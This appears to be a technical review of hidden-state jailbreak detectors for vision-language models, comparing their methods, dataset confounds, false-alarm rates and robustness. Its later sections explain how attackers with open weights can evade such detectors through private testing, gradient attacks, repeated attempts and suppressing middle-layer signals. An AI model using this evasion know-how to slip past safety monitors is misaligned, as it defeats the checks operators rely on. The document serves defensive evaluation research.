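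The comparison also uses smaller models, adds prompt injections, and leaves out MCD, the version with the higher AUROC in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, so it doesn't contradict RCS's original results. Both papers find that a threshold that works on familiar benign data can produce many false alarms on new data. With RCS's rule for setting the threshold, KCD flagged 93% of the benign images on Phi-3.5.

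GPT-4.1-Mini had the highest F1 in SALLIE's tests, at 0.93, and raised almost no false alarms. It was only given each input and asked to judge whether it was an attack. It did better than SALLIE on text but worse on images, where its F1 was 0.85. The main advantages of the hidden-state detectors are that they need no second model and generate no text.

### Projecting one layer onto another

Wang and colleagues' detector, SASA, uses the same logistic regression on the first-word logits as their baseline, but changes the hidden states before they reach the output. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it replaces the state at layer 13 at every token position with

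$$x'_{13} = \frac{x_{13} \cdot x_{15}}{x_{15} \cdot x_{15}}\, x_{15}$$

If $x_{13}$ is (4, 2) and $x_{15}$ is (1, 1), the new state is (3, 3), the part of $x_{13}$ that lies along $x_{15}$. Wang and colleagues describe the operation as projecting the middle layer onto the earlier one, but their printed formula projects the earlier layer onto the middle one. The model then continues from the altered layer 13. If the first pass stops at layer 15, only layers 14 and 15 have to run twice, so the extra computation should be small.

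SASA and the baseline train on the same 330 examples, which come from the datasets also used for SASA's main tests. Without SASA, attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of the three safety datasets. SASA reduced the success rate to 0.64% on MM-SafetyBench, 5.25% on VLGuard and zero on FigStep. Compared with the plain classifier, it raised accuracy on VLGuard from 59.19% to 94.38% and reduced the share of harmless MM-Vet prompts wrongly flagged from 12.5% to 4%. With MiniGPT-v2, it wrongly flagged 13% of the MM-Vet prompts.

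Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the middle layer's better understanding of the input, but their tests on Qwen-VL-7B cast doubt on this. Projecting with layers 18 and 17 gave the best overall accuracy, 98.46%, but layers 7 and 6 still gave 96.53%. The early pair also beat the plain classifier on both VLGuard and MM-Vet, although by their account the model hasn't yet understood the input at that depth. Much of the benefit may come from the projection itself. Projecting onto a random direction, or onto the state from an unrelated prompt, would test this.

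Classifiers trained on VLGuard alone were more than 80% accurate on MM-SafetyBench. Classifiers trained on other datasets reached 100% accuracy on FigStep for LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2. But FigStep has no benign prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%.

### Selecting neurons across layers

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, first tested how well single-layer classifiers transfer between datasets. They trained linear classifiers for Janus-Pro-7B, each on one kind of jailbreak and harmless prompts from MM-Vet. At nearly every layer, accuracy was close to 100% on new prompts from the same sources. But when they also tested on other attacks and other harmless prompts, the worst accuracy at every layer was below 80%.

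This seems to conflict with RCS, which uses a single layer successfully. But RCS trains on six datasets instead of two, so the diversity of the training data may matter more than the number of layers. RCS also reports an average over its test data, which can hide a poor result on one source.

Gan and colleagues' solution is to use only some of the numbers in each hidden state, which they call neurons, and to combine several layers. They start with jailbreaks that the model answered. At one layer at a time, they multiply the output $o$ by $1-m$, where the mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, and look for the mask that minimises

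$$\lambda\|m\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(m, x),\ \text{refusal}\big)$$

The first term keeps the mask small so that it suppresses few neurons, and the second term is small when the masked model $f$ opens with a refusal such as "Sorry". A neuron with a mask value of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its activation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gan and colleagues select the neurons with mask values above 0.4 in every fifth layer and train a support vector machine on their combined activations. They call the selected neurons JailNeurons.

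The search finds neurons whose suppression makes the model output "Sorry", but this doesn't prove that these neurons carry information about jailbreaks. Suppressing them might also make the model refuse harmless prompts. The detector can still work because the final classifier separately learns how the activations differ between jailbreaks and benign prompts.

The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of at most 5%. All the jailbreaks had succeeded against the undefended model. JAMLLM uses gradients to optimise its attacks.

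| Model | Training attack | JailbreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | JailbreakV | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

JailbreakV already contains FigStep attacks, so JAMLLM is the only unseen attack for the detectors trained on JailbreakV. Detectors trained on FigStep alone do much worse on JAMLLM, which suggests that the classifier partly learns the style of its training attack even after neuron selection.

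### Training without any jailbreaks

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem by leaving jailbreaks out of training. Its method, Learning to Detect, trains a linear classifier at each layer on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The unsafe ones are undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench, each with a matching generated picture. The classifiers' outputs form a vector $S$ with one probability of harm for each layer whose classifier is accurate.

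An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, then learns the usual pattern of these probabilities from 320 safe inputs. The detector flags a prompt if the reconstruction $\hat{S}$ is poor:

$$\delta = \|\hat{S} - S\|^2$$

Suppose a safe prompt has probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.10) at three layers, a jailbreak has (0.40, 0.50, 0.30), and the autoencoder reconstructs both as (0.10, 0.10, 0.10). The error is 0.005 for the safe prompt and 0.29 for the jailbreak. In the paper's tests, the average probabilities for jailbreaks were mostly between those for safe prompts and undisguised harmful prompts, so the attacks reduced the signal but didn't erase it.

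The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all five attacks tested (MML, JOOD, HADES, VAJM and UMK) on all three models. HiddenDetect averaged 0.867 on LLaVA, 0.676 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.941 on CogVLM. On LLaVA, it scored 0.993 on VAJM and 0.931 on UMK, the two attacks with adversarial noise, but only 0.453 on MML, perhaps because a list of refusal words is of little use while the request is still encrypted.

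These nearly perfect results need a cautious reading because the safe and unsafe training texts differ in topic and form. The safe inputs are visual questions from the GQA dataset, such as whether a vehicle is tall and large, while the unsafe ones are requests for help with crimes. The images for both come from the same generator, which removes one other difference. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate from layer 4. The paper concludes that images make the concept of safety emerge earlier, but simple differences in wording could also explain the early accuracy. The autoencoder flags anything that departs from the pattern of its safe examples, so it might detect MML because an encrypted prompt is unusual, rather than because the hidden request is harmful. Testing it on encrypted harmless requests would help show which explanation is right.

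### Requirements and costs

Most of these detectors process the prompt in a single pass and add little computation. RCS takes 4% to 5.5% longer than the model's own forward pass. The JailNeurons detector takes 1.02 seconds on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while the model takes 12.08 seconds to generate a complete answer. SALLIE's search is slower because it compares each prompt with tens of thousands of stored examples. Reducing Gemma-3's hidden states to 64 numbers cut the search time for images from about a second to under 50 milliseconds, with almost no loss of accuracy on the validation data.

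The table also includes HiddenDetect and the detector based on safety heads, SAHs. The attacks in the results above target the model, not the detector.

| Detector | Signal read | Layers | Labelled data | Added cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of logits to 20 refusal-related words | 16–29 in LLaVA-1.6 | 12 prompts, plus examples for the word list and threshold | Lens readings | LLaVA-1.6, CogVLM, Qwen-VL-Chat |
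| SAHs | Activations of selected attention heads | Wherever the heads are | One or two pairs to find heads, plus validation prompts | Small classifier, then a second pass with an added note | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT4, Qwen-VL-Chat |
| RCS | Compressed hidden state, distance to both classes | One middle layer | 2,000 prompts, plus pairs for choosing the layer | 4–5.5% of a forward pass | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 |
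| SALLIE | Share of malicious neighbours | A range that varies by model and input type | About 65,000 stored and 20,000 for validation | 0.04–1.7 s for the search, 3–11 GB of storage | Gemma-3, Phi-3.5, SmolVLM2, Gemma-4 |
| SASA | First-word logits after a projection | 15 and 13, or 18 and 17, then the output | 330 prompts | About two extra layers if the first pass stops early | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-VL |
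| JailNeurons | Selected numbers from hidden states | Every third or fifth | A few hundred prompts, including successful jailbreaks | Small classifier; gradients needed during training | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL, Janus-Pro |
| Learning to Detect | Probability of harm at each layer | All with an accurate classifier | 100 safe–unsafe pairs and 320 safe inputs, plus validation data | One classifier per layer and an autoencoder | LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, CogVLM |

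## Whether the test scores measure harm or differences between datasets

In most tests with images, the harmful prompts come from a few templates, such as FigStep's numbered lists, and the benign prompts come from other datasets, so a detector can score well by recognising where a prompt comes from. On one such test, a detector trained without harmful prompts reached an AUROC of 0.977 using embeddings from a model unrelated to the VLM, while HiddenDetect reached 0.805. Stricter comparisons suggest that hidden states carry information about harm, but detectors built on them often wrongly flag many benign prompts from new sources.

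The same problem affects some of the evidence about layers. The harmful and harmless clusters that Wang and colleagues saw around layer 15 came from different datasets, so the layer might only be separating pictures of text from everyday photographs.

### HiddenDetect on a different test

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compared several detectors using JailDAM's test set-up. JailDAM trains an autoencoder on benign prompts and flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The benign prompts come from MM-Vet-v2, a successor to MM-Vet. The set-up uses 414 of them (four fifths) for training and leaves about 100 for testing. The harmful prompts come from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K.

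The paper added two simple detectors that measure how far a new prompt lies from the 414 benign ones. One uses the three nearest neighbours and the other the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike RCS, they use no malicious examples and no compression network. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Source of the features | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |
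| GradSafe | LLaVA | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |

Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.997 for HiddenDetect on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep images. Several differences in set-up may have contributed to the fall:

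- The benign prompts come from MM-Vet-v2 instead of MM-Vet, and there are about half as many.
- Jiang and colleagues used eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios. The re-test mentions no such selection, so it may include the five milder scenarios.
- The paper explains how it ran GradSafe and JailDAM, but not how it ran HiddenDetect. The word list, prompt format or layers could differ from the original.

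The choice of scenarios can't explain the result on FigStep, because Jiang and colleagues used all ten of its topics. Chance may explain some of it. GradSafe's area under the precision–recall curve on FigStep was 0.237, which would be impossible if half the prompts were harmful, so FigStep prompts must have been a minority in a small test. With 100 benign prompts and, say, 40 from FigStep, the margin of error would be about ±0.11, still much less than the drop from 0.846 to 0.577.

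*SALLIE* also re-tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the public code. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts, HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep jailbreaks in the test but only 17% of the harmful text requests from StrongREJECT. (The paper describes HiddenDetect as measuring deviation from a set of benign reference points, which doesn't match Jiang and colleagues' account, so it is unclear exactly what it ran.)

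This failure on FigStep is less surprising given that a detector with an AUROC of 0.846 would catch only about 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, assuming scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The original result and both re-tests show that FigStep images are difficult for HiddenDetect, but the measured difficulty varies.

### What the FLAVA result implies

A detector built on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model from LLaVA, reached an AUROC of 0.977. FLAVA's embeddings can't show whether LLaVA is about to refuse, and the detector was trained without harmful examples, so it could only measure how much a prompt differed from MM-Vet-v2.

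*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* concludes from these experiments that VLM hidden states contain highly discriminative safety information. The FLAVA result undermines this conclusion, because using LLaVA's layer 16 instead of FLAVA improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by less than 0.02. Some of the differences FLAVA captures may well reflect harmful content, since a general embedding should distinguish a picture of a weapon from one of a salad. But a detector trained only on benign prompts cannot separate those differences from differences in layout or image quality.

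The result shows that a high AUROC on this test is poor evidence that a method detects harm. It doesn't show that HiddenDetect relies on differences between the datasets, because a method that did should have scored much higher.

The methods rank differently on the paper's own benchmark, which it also used to test RCS. With LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC rose to 0.901, well above those of JailDAM and the best classifier on FLAVA embeddings, even though the FLAVA classifier now had malicious examples to learn from. HiddenDetect's AUROC was lower on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.799) and InternVL3-8B (0.759), but still higher than the FLAVA classifier's. This suggests that HiddenDetect's score captures more than the general appearance of a prompt.

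The benchmark is harder partly because XSTest and FigTxt each supply both harmful and benign text prompts, so recognising either source doesn't tell a detector whether a prompt is harmful. A detector could still classify the image prompts by source, because all 450 benign ones come from VizWiz and all 350 malicious ones come from FigStep or the set of adversarially altered images.

Suppose a detector recognised these image sources perfectly and gave every text prompt the same middling score. The malicious image prompts, 39% of the malicious total, would outrank every benign prompt. The remaining 61% would outrank the VizWiz prompts, 45% of the benign total, and tie with the others. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC would be

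$$0.39 \times 1 + 0.61 \times \left(0.45 + \frac{0.55}{2}\right) \approx 0.83$$

A detector that used no information about harm could therefore reach a pooled AUROC of 0.83. To reach its best result with LLaVA, 0.986, RCS must have an AUROC of at least about 0.96 on the text prompts alone. By the same calculation, HiddenDetect must have at least 0.71. So both detectors separate harmful from benign text prompts that share a source, but the pooled scores don't show whether they can do this for images.

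### Classifying the image without the language model

Zheng and colleagues ran a control for SAHs, their detector based on attention heads. They trained the same kind of classifier on activations from LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image before it reaches the language model and does not receive the typed question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the activations | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard |
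|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, best head | 92.61 | 50.00 |
| Vision encoder, best 16 heads | 94.04 | 50.00 |
| Vision encoder, best 32 heads | 93.28 | 50.00 |
| Language model, last prompt token | 95.38 | 98.42 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the language model adds only 1.3 percentage points to the best result from the vision encoder. Zheng and colleagues explain that the harmful and benign prompts in this test differ only in their images. The encoder may recognise harmful pictures and words, or some difference in how the two sets of images were made. The benign images came from a separate study that followed a similar procedure, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Either way, 95% accuracy on this test is little evidence that the detector uses the language model's safety training.

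VLGuard gives the opposite result. Accuracy was exactly 50.00% in all three cases, as one would expect if each image appeared once with a harmless question and once with a harmful one. A classifier given only the image would then label both versions the same and get exactly one right. Accuracy with the language model's activations was 98.42%, so they contain information that the image alone doesn't.

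However, that something could come entirely from the typed question. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the question without the image, and such a classifier might do just as well on VLGuard. A detector that combined an image classifier for MM-SafetyBench with a text classifier for VLGuard could still miss requests that are harmful only when the image and text are read together. Researchers could test for this with prompts that neither an image-only nor a text-only classifier can label correctly.

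### False alarms on unfamiliar benign prompts

A detector that recognises datasets rather than harm should raise false alarms on harmless prompts from unfamiliar datasets. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* tested this with JailDAM, after training its autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet. The original test used the rest of MM-Vet and harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench. A second test added harmless prompts from VQA-RAD, which contains questions about medical images, and Alpaca, which contains ordinary text instructions.

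| Measure | Familiar benign prompts only | With VQA-RAD and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 94.9% | 56.9% |

The share of flags that are correct exaggerates the change, because it falls whenever a test contains more benign prompts, even if the detector flags the same proportion of them. The AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to benign prompts, and it also fell sharply.

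JailDAM's reconstruction errors averaged 0.099 for the familiar benign prompts, 0.158 for the harmful ones and 0.166 for VQA-RAD. Harmless questions about medical scans therefore scored as more suspicious, on average, than jailbreaks. The text instructions had lower errors, so unfamiliarity doesn't always cause a false alarm.

The paper attributes over-rejection to JailDAM's reliance on benign examples. Adding a second autoencoder, trained on malicious prompts, raised the AUROC on the paper's own benchmark. At the thresholds used, the share of attacks caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%, so the malicious examples didn't solve over-rejection. A different threshold could have reduced false positives further by giving up some of the additional detections.

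HiddenDetect flagged 16.8% of the benign prompts in the same benchmark with LLaVA, similar to RCS's false positive rates. JailGuard, a detector that alters an input several times and checks whether the model's answers diverge, flagged 35.3%. With Qwen, it wrongly flagged a request to read a blurry CAPTCHA because the model read different characters each time. This failure didn't involve hidden states, but it shows that a harmless property of an input can affect a detector's score.

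Benign-only detectors built on LLaVA's own hidden states might fail on medical images too. The paper doesn't report testing its Mahalanobis detector on VQA-RAD, so the 0.994 score on MM-Vet-v2 is weak evidence of how the detector would handle ordinary inputs.

### Matched pairs

The most direct way to control for differences between datasets is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that is as similar as possible. The SGXSTest pairs do this for text, but the paper uses them only to choose layers. The scores compare a model's layers and don't measure how many pairs a detector would rank correctly.

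Pairs of harmful and harmless requests can be used to measure both how often the harmful version scores higher within its pair and the AUROC across all prompts. Suppose a detector gives the harmful and harmless versions of one request 0.9 and 0.7, and those of another 0.4 and 0.2. The harmful version scores higher in both pairs, so the detector responds to harm when everything else is held constant. But its AUROC is only 0.75, because the second harmful prompt scores below the first harmless one, so no single threshold would classify all four correctly. Reporting both measurements would show whether a detector fails to detect harm or detects it but is also sensitive to the topic.

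XSTest matches safe prompts to harmful ones more loosely, by making the safe prompts sound dangerous. In the original tests by Jiang and colleagues, HiddenDetect scored lower on XSTest than on MM-SafetyBench with all three models, which is consistent with differences between datasets helping the detector somewhat. But it did very well on FigTxt, so a partly shared format doesn't always make detection harder.

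Results for images are more mixed. Layout alone doesn't explain how well Wang and colleagues' first-word classifier did on MM-SafetyBench, but the vision-encoder control suggests that general visual information could be enough for a similar result.

The paired scenes from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues are a stricter test because the typed question gave no clue to the right answer. Readings from the last prompt token predicted the human labels with an AUROC of about 0.8 at best. This suggests that scores near 1 may drop when the harm depends on details of an otherwise ordinary image. But judging whether an activity is dangerous is a different task from recognising a malicious request, so the result isn't a direct estimate of jailbreak detection.

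A stronger jailbreak test would vary format and harm independently. It would include harmful and harmless lists in FigStep's style, and harmful and harmless questions about ordinary photographs, all with similar wording. Researchers could train a detector on the harmful lists and the harmless questions about photographs, the combination in many current tests, and then test it on the harmless lists and the harmful questions about photographs. A detector that had learned to recognize format instead of harm would misclassify most of those prompts.

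### From AUROC to correct alarms

Even a detector that recognises harm can be impractical if harmful prompts are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of traffic that is harmful, $d$ the share of harmful prompts the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. Any of the 9,900 benign prompts it flags are false alarms. The last column gives the AUROC that such a detector would have if its scores for harmful and benign prompts followed normal distributions with equal spread.

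| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.990 |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.998 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% | 0.9996 |

At this detection rate, five out of six flags would be wrong even with an AUROC of 0.99. Small differences in AUROC near 1 matter a great deal, and tests with a few hundred benign prompts can't measure them reliably. Operators therefore can't estimate the number of false alarms from papers that report only AUROC.

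Many benchmarks also obscure the effect of false positives by using similar numbers of harmful and benign prompts. In the balanced test in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, the MCD version of RCS detected 97.2% of attacks on LLaVA but also flagged 15.2% of benign prompts. If 1% of traffic were harmful, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. If its scores were approximately normally distributed, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce its detection rate to about half.

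The precision a system needs depends on what it does with flagged requests. Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second, slower check. But if the system refuses every flagged request, this detector would cause it to refuse 15 of every 100 harmless ones.

### Thresholds on new data

A strict threshold doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate in use. *SALLIE* set its threshold for a rate of at most 0.1%, but the rate on test prompts from other sources was often much higher. The last two columns below show the calculated precision when 1% of prompts are harmful, first with the false positive rate from the test and then with the intended 0.1%.

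| Model and input | Attacks caught | False positive rate on test | Precision with that rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, images | 100% | 10.7% | 9% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B, text | 76.8% | 6.0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E2B, text | 66.7% | 2.3% | 22% | 87% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, text | 65.7% | 0.5% | 57% | 87% |

The Gemma-4 result uses shared settings with a new threshold, while the other results use full calibration. For Phi-3.5 on images, the false positive rate was 10.7%, over 100 times the target. The detector flagged 5% of MM-Vet prompts, 9% of HallusionBench prompts, and 37% of the 60 LLaVA-Bench prompts, so the overall rate depends on how many prompts the test drew from each source. An operator whose users mostly sent requests like those in LLaVA-Bench would see more than three times the overall rate of false alarms.

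The text validation set had more than 14,000 benign prompts, but nearly all came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A set that large can estimate the false positive rate on exam questions precisely, but it provides little evidence about the rate on hotel reviews or ordinary instructions. The Gemma-3 detector flagged none of the clean hotel reviews but 11% of the harmless prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset.

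Other detectors had even higher false positive rates in the same tests. With Phi-3.5, one training run of KCD flagged 347 of 600 benign text prompts. PIShield, a text-based detector of prompt injections, flagged every benign prompt. The re-test of PIShield used the same validation prompts to fit the classifier and choose its threshold, which probably made the threshold look safer than it was.

Finding no false positives on a small benign test leaves considerable uncertainty about the true rate. With shared settings and a new threshold, SALLIE flagged none of the 460 benign test images on Phi-3.5 and caught 97.5% of the attacks, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 0.8%. At that rate, if 1% of traffic were harmful, about 45% of flags would be wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,700 benign prompts with no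 false alarms, all drawn from the kind of traffic the detector will face.

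## Attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates for these methods come from attacks aimed only at the VLM. Those rates may not hold against attackers who also know about the detector, because they can look for inputs that evade it. Gan and colleagues tested their JailNeurons detector against such attackers, and it caught 90.3% of the attacks. However, they leave out several details needed to interpret that figure.

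### Four kinds of test

Tests of a detector differ in how much the attacker knows and does:

- Known attacks are of a type that the developers used to train the detector or choose its settings.
- Unseen attack types played no part in training or in the choice of settings.
- Optimised images carry noise computed from the model's gradients, without regard to any detector.
- Adaptive attacks come from someone who knows the detector and tries to obtain a harmful answer without triggering it.

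The categories are ordered by the attacker's knowledge and effort, but detectors don't always score lower on more severe tests. With LLaVA-1.6, for example, HiddenDetect did far better on the optimised images of VAJM than on the encrypted requests of MML, which need no gradients. The categories can also overlap, since developers can train a detector on optimised images.

The table gives the most severe published test for each detector.

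| Detector | Most severe test | Result | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Optimised images, tested by other researchers | AUROC from 0.533 to 0.993 on VAJM and UMK | None in the main results |
| SAHs | Optimised images | ASR of 1.3% and 7.3% | None in the main results |
| RCS | Optimised images, pooled with other attacks | No separate score | None |
| SALLIE | Existing jailbreaks and prompt injections, no optimised images | 80% caught on Phi-3.5-Vision | None in the main results |
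| SASA | A dataset absent from training | Over 80% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench | None in the main results |
| Learning to Detect | Optimised images | AUROC from 0.970 to 1.000 on VAJM and UMK | Left to future work |
| JailNeurons | Adaptive attack | 90.3% caught | Yes, with altered images |

Jiang and colleagues concede that some adversarial inputs may evade HiddenDetect. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* notes that attackers could study RCS to get around it, but doesn't test this. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that its evaluation can't account for attacks that deliberately manipulate internal representations.

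### Images optimised against the model alone

Zheng and colleagues found that SAHs reduced the attack success rate on two sets of optimised images, from 66.2% to 1.3% on ADV-64 and from 65.1% to 7.3% on ImgJP. The detector therefore stopped at least 98% of the otherwise successful attacks on ADV-64 and 89% of those on ImgJP. The researchers describe only the ImgJP result as zero-shot, which suggests that they trained the detector on examples from ADV-64.

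Neither result shows how SAHs would perform against an adaptive attack. The people who made these images were trying to change the model's answer and had no reason to avoid the activations that SAHs uses. Suppose 1,000 images would all jailbreak a model, and a detector catches 990 of them. An attacker who ignores the detector and picks an image at random fails 99% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the detector can check all 1,000 and send one of the ten it misses, so the 99% detection rate doesn't predict how often this attacker will fail.

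The SAHs results on optimised images also do not include harmless questions paired with similarly altered images. A detector that flagged any image with unusual noise would produce the same fall in ASR. Such a detector would still be useful against these attacks but might miss a jailbreak image with less noise.

HiddenDetect's results on optimised images vary widely. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks* tested it on VAJM and UMK, first with benign prompts from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images, and then with ones from MM-Vet-v2. The table gives AUROCs for HiddenDetect and the paper's own method, Learning to Detect (LtD).

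| Model | Benign prompts | HiddenDetect, VAJM | HiddenDetect, UMK | LtD, VAJM | LtD, UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.993 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet-v2 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.996 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.744 | 0.533 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet-v2 | 0.864 | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| CogVLM | SEED-Bench | 0.977 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
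| CogVLM | MM-Vet-v2 | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.994 | 0.990 |

The attacks are the same in both tests of each model, so the changes come from the benign prompts. HiddenDetect performs close to chance in one of the six UMK results, even without an adaptive attacker.

Gan and colleagues report the share of JAMLLM attacks caught at a false positive rate of at most 5%. HiddenDetect caught 34.0% with LLaVA-1.5, 36.3% with Qwen2-VL, 61.1% with Janus-Pro and 65.3% with MiniGPT-4. Part of the gap between these rates and the much higher AUROCs for LLaVA-1.6 comes from the metric. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.838 would mean catching about 40% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

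The tests are also less varied than they appear from their names. VAJM, ADV-64 and the 200 optimised images in the RCS benchmark all come from the same work by Qi and colleagues, and JAMLLM and ImgJP both come from work by Niu and colleagues. A detector could do well on every set except UMK by recognising the traces of two methods.

Some of the attacks don't work on the model under test. According to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, Qwen2.5-VL refused most of the prompts paired with Qi and colleagues' images. Catching those prompts raises the detection rate but prevents few harmful answers.

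### The test on JailNeurons

Gan and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker knows the whole defence and alters the image to get a harmful answer while evading the detector. They tried several attack settings and tested the detector against the one they considered strongest. The detector still caught 90.3% of the attacks.

They don't say which model they used, how many images they tested or what the false positive rate was. Without knowing the model, it is hard to tell whether the attacker's knowledge helped at all. Against ordinary JAMLLM images, the detector trained on JailbreakV caught 94.2% with LLaVA-1.5 and 85.3% with Janus-Pro. If the adaptive test used LLaVA-1.5, the detection rate fell by about four percentage points. If it used Janus-Pro, the rate rose by about five percentage points, which would suggest the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one.

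Gan and colleagues also don't report whether the model still gave harmful answers to the altered images. Suppose they tested 1,000 images and the detector missed 97. If the model refused all 97, no attack succeeded. But suppose the model gave harmful answers to only 200 of the 1,000 images, including all 97 that the detector missed. The detector would have caught 103 of the 200 working attacks, or 51.5%, even though its overall detection rate was 90.3%.

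Some of the detector's misses in the ordinary tests weren't clear jailbreaks. Any reply without an explicit refusal counted as a jailbreak. That included some vague or evasive replies to JAMLLM prompts, and the detector often classified those prompts as benign. If the adaptive test used the same rule, the 90.3% figure could understate how well the detector caught harmful cases.

They conclude that an attacker faces a dilemma, because image changes strong enough to produce a harmful answer "inevitably" cause changes that the detector can recognise. One attack that failed most of the time is weak evidence for such a general claim. They chose that attack as the strongest because its optimisation made the most progress, but it may not have been the one that most often evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer. A different attack might also do better.

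### Open weights and continuous images

Anyone can download the models in these studies. An attacker who also has the detector can reproduce its scores on their own computer and test inputs without the operator noticing. The operator may then see only the input that worked.

Even a small miss rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. With a 9.7% chance of success per attempt, and attempts that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

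$$1 - 0.903^n$$

after $n$ attempts. This is 51% after seven attempts and 87% after 20. Real attempts aren't independent, and some inputs that evade the detector may not obtain a harmful answer, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. Rate limits and account bans can make repeated attempts expensive on a hosted service, but they have no effect on tests that an attacker runs privately.

An operator could keep the threshold and the training examples secret, which would make the attacker's copy less accurate. An operator using HiddenDetect has less to hide, because its word list and the layers it uses for LLaVA-1.6 are public. None of these detectors' main results show how much protection secrecy would give.

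Images give the attacker more freedom than text does. An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas replacing a word swaps one fixed vector for another and usually changes the meaning of the prompt. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, contains about 339,000 numbers that the attacker can adjust. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks* describes image input as a continuous, high-dimensional attack surface for this reason.

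Many detectors have scores that change smoothly with the hidden states, so an attacker can use gradients to see how the image affects both the score and the model's answer. SALLIE's score changes in jumps, whenever a neighbour from one class replaces one from the other. This could make a gradient-based attack fail, but other attacks might still succeed, so a test that used only gradients could make SALLIE look more robust than it is.

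### Whether more layers make evasion harder

Attacks designed without a detector in mind tend to leave traces in the model's middle layers. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks* suggests this is because they mainly target the output. That is a good reason to read those layers, but it doesn't cover an attacker who also tries to hide the traces.

Layers only add to the hidden state, so an early change can carry through many later layers, and reading 14 layers doesn't make evasion 14 times harder. The detector also usually reduces its readings to a single score. In the invented example for HiddenDetect, the harmful prompt scored 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06 at five layers, for an area of 0.29. If the three middle scores fell to 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05, the area would be 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.20. The harmful prompt would pass even though it still scored higher than the benign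 one at four of the five layers.

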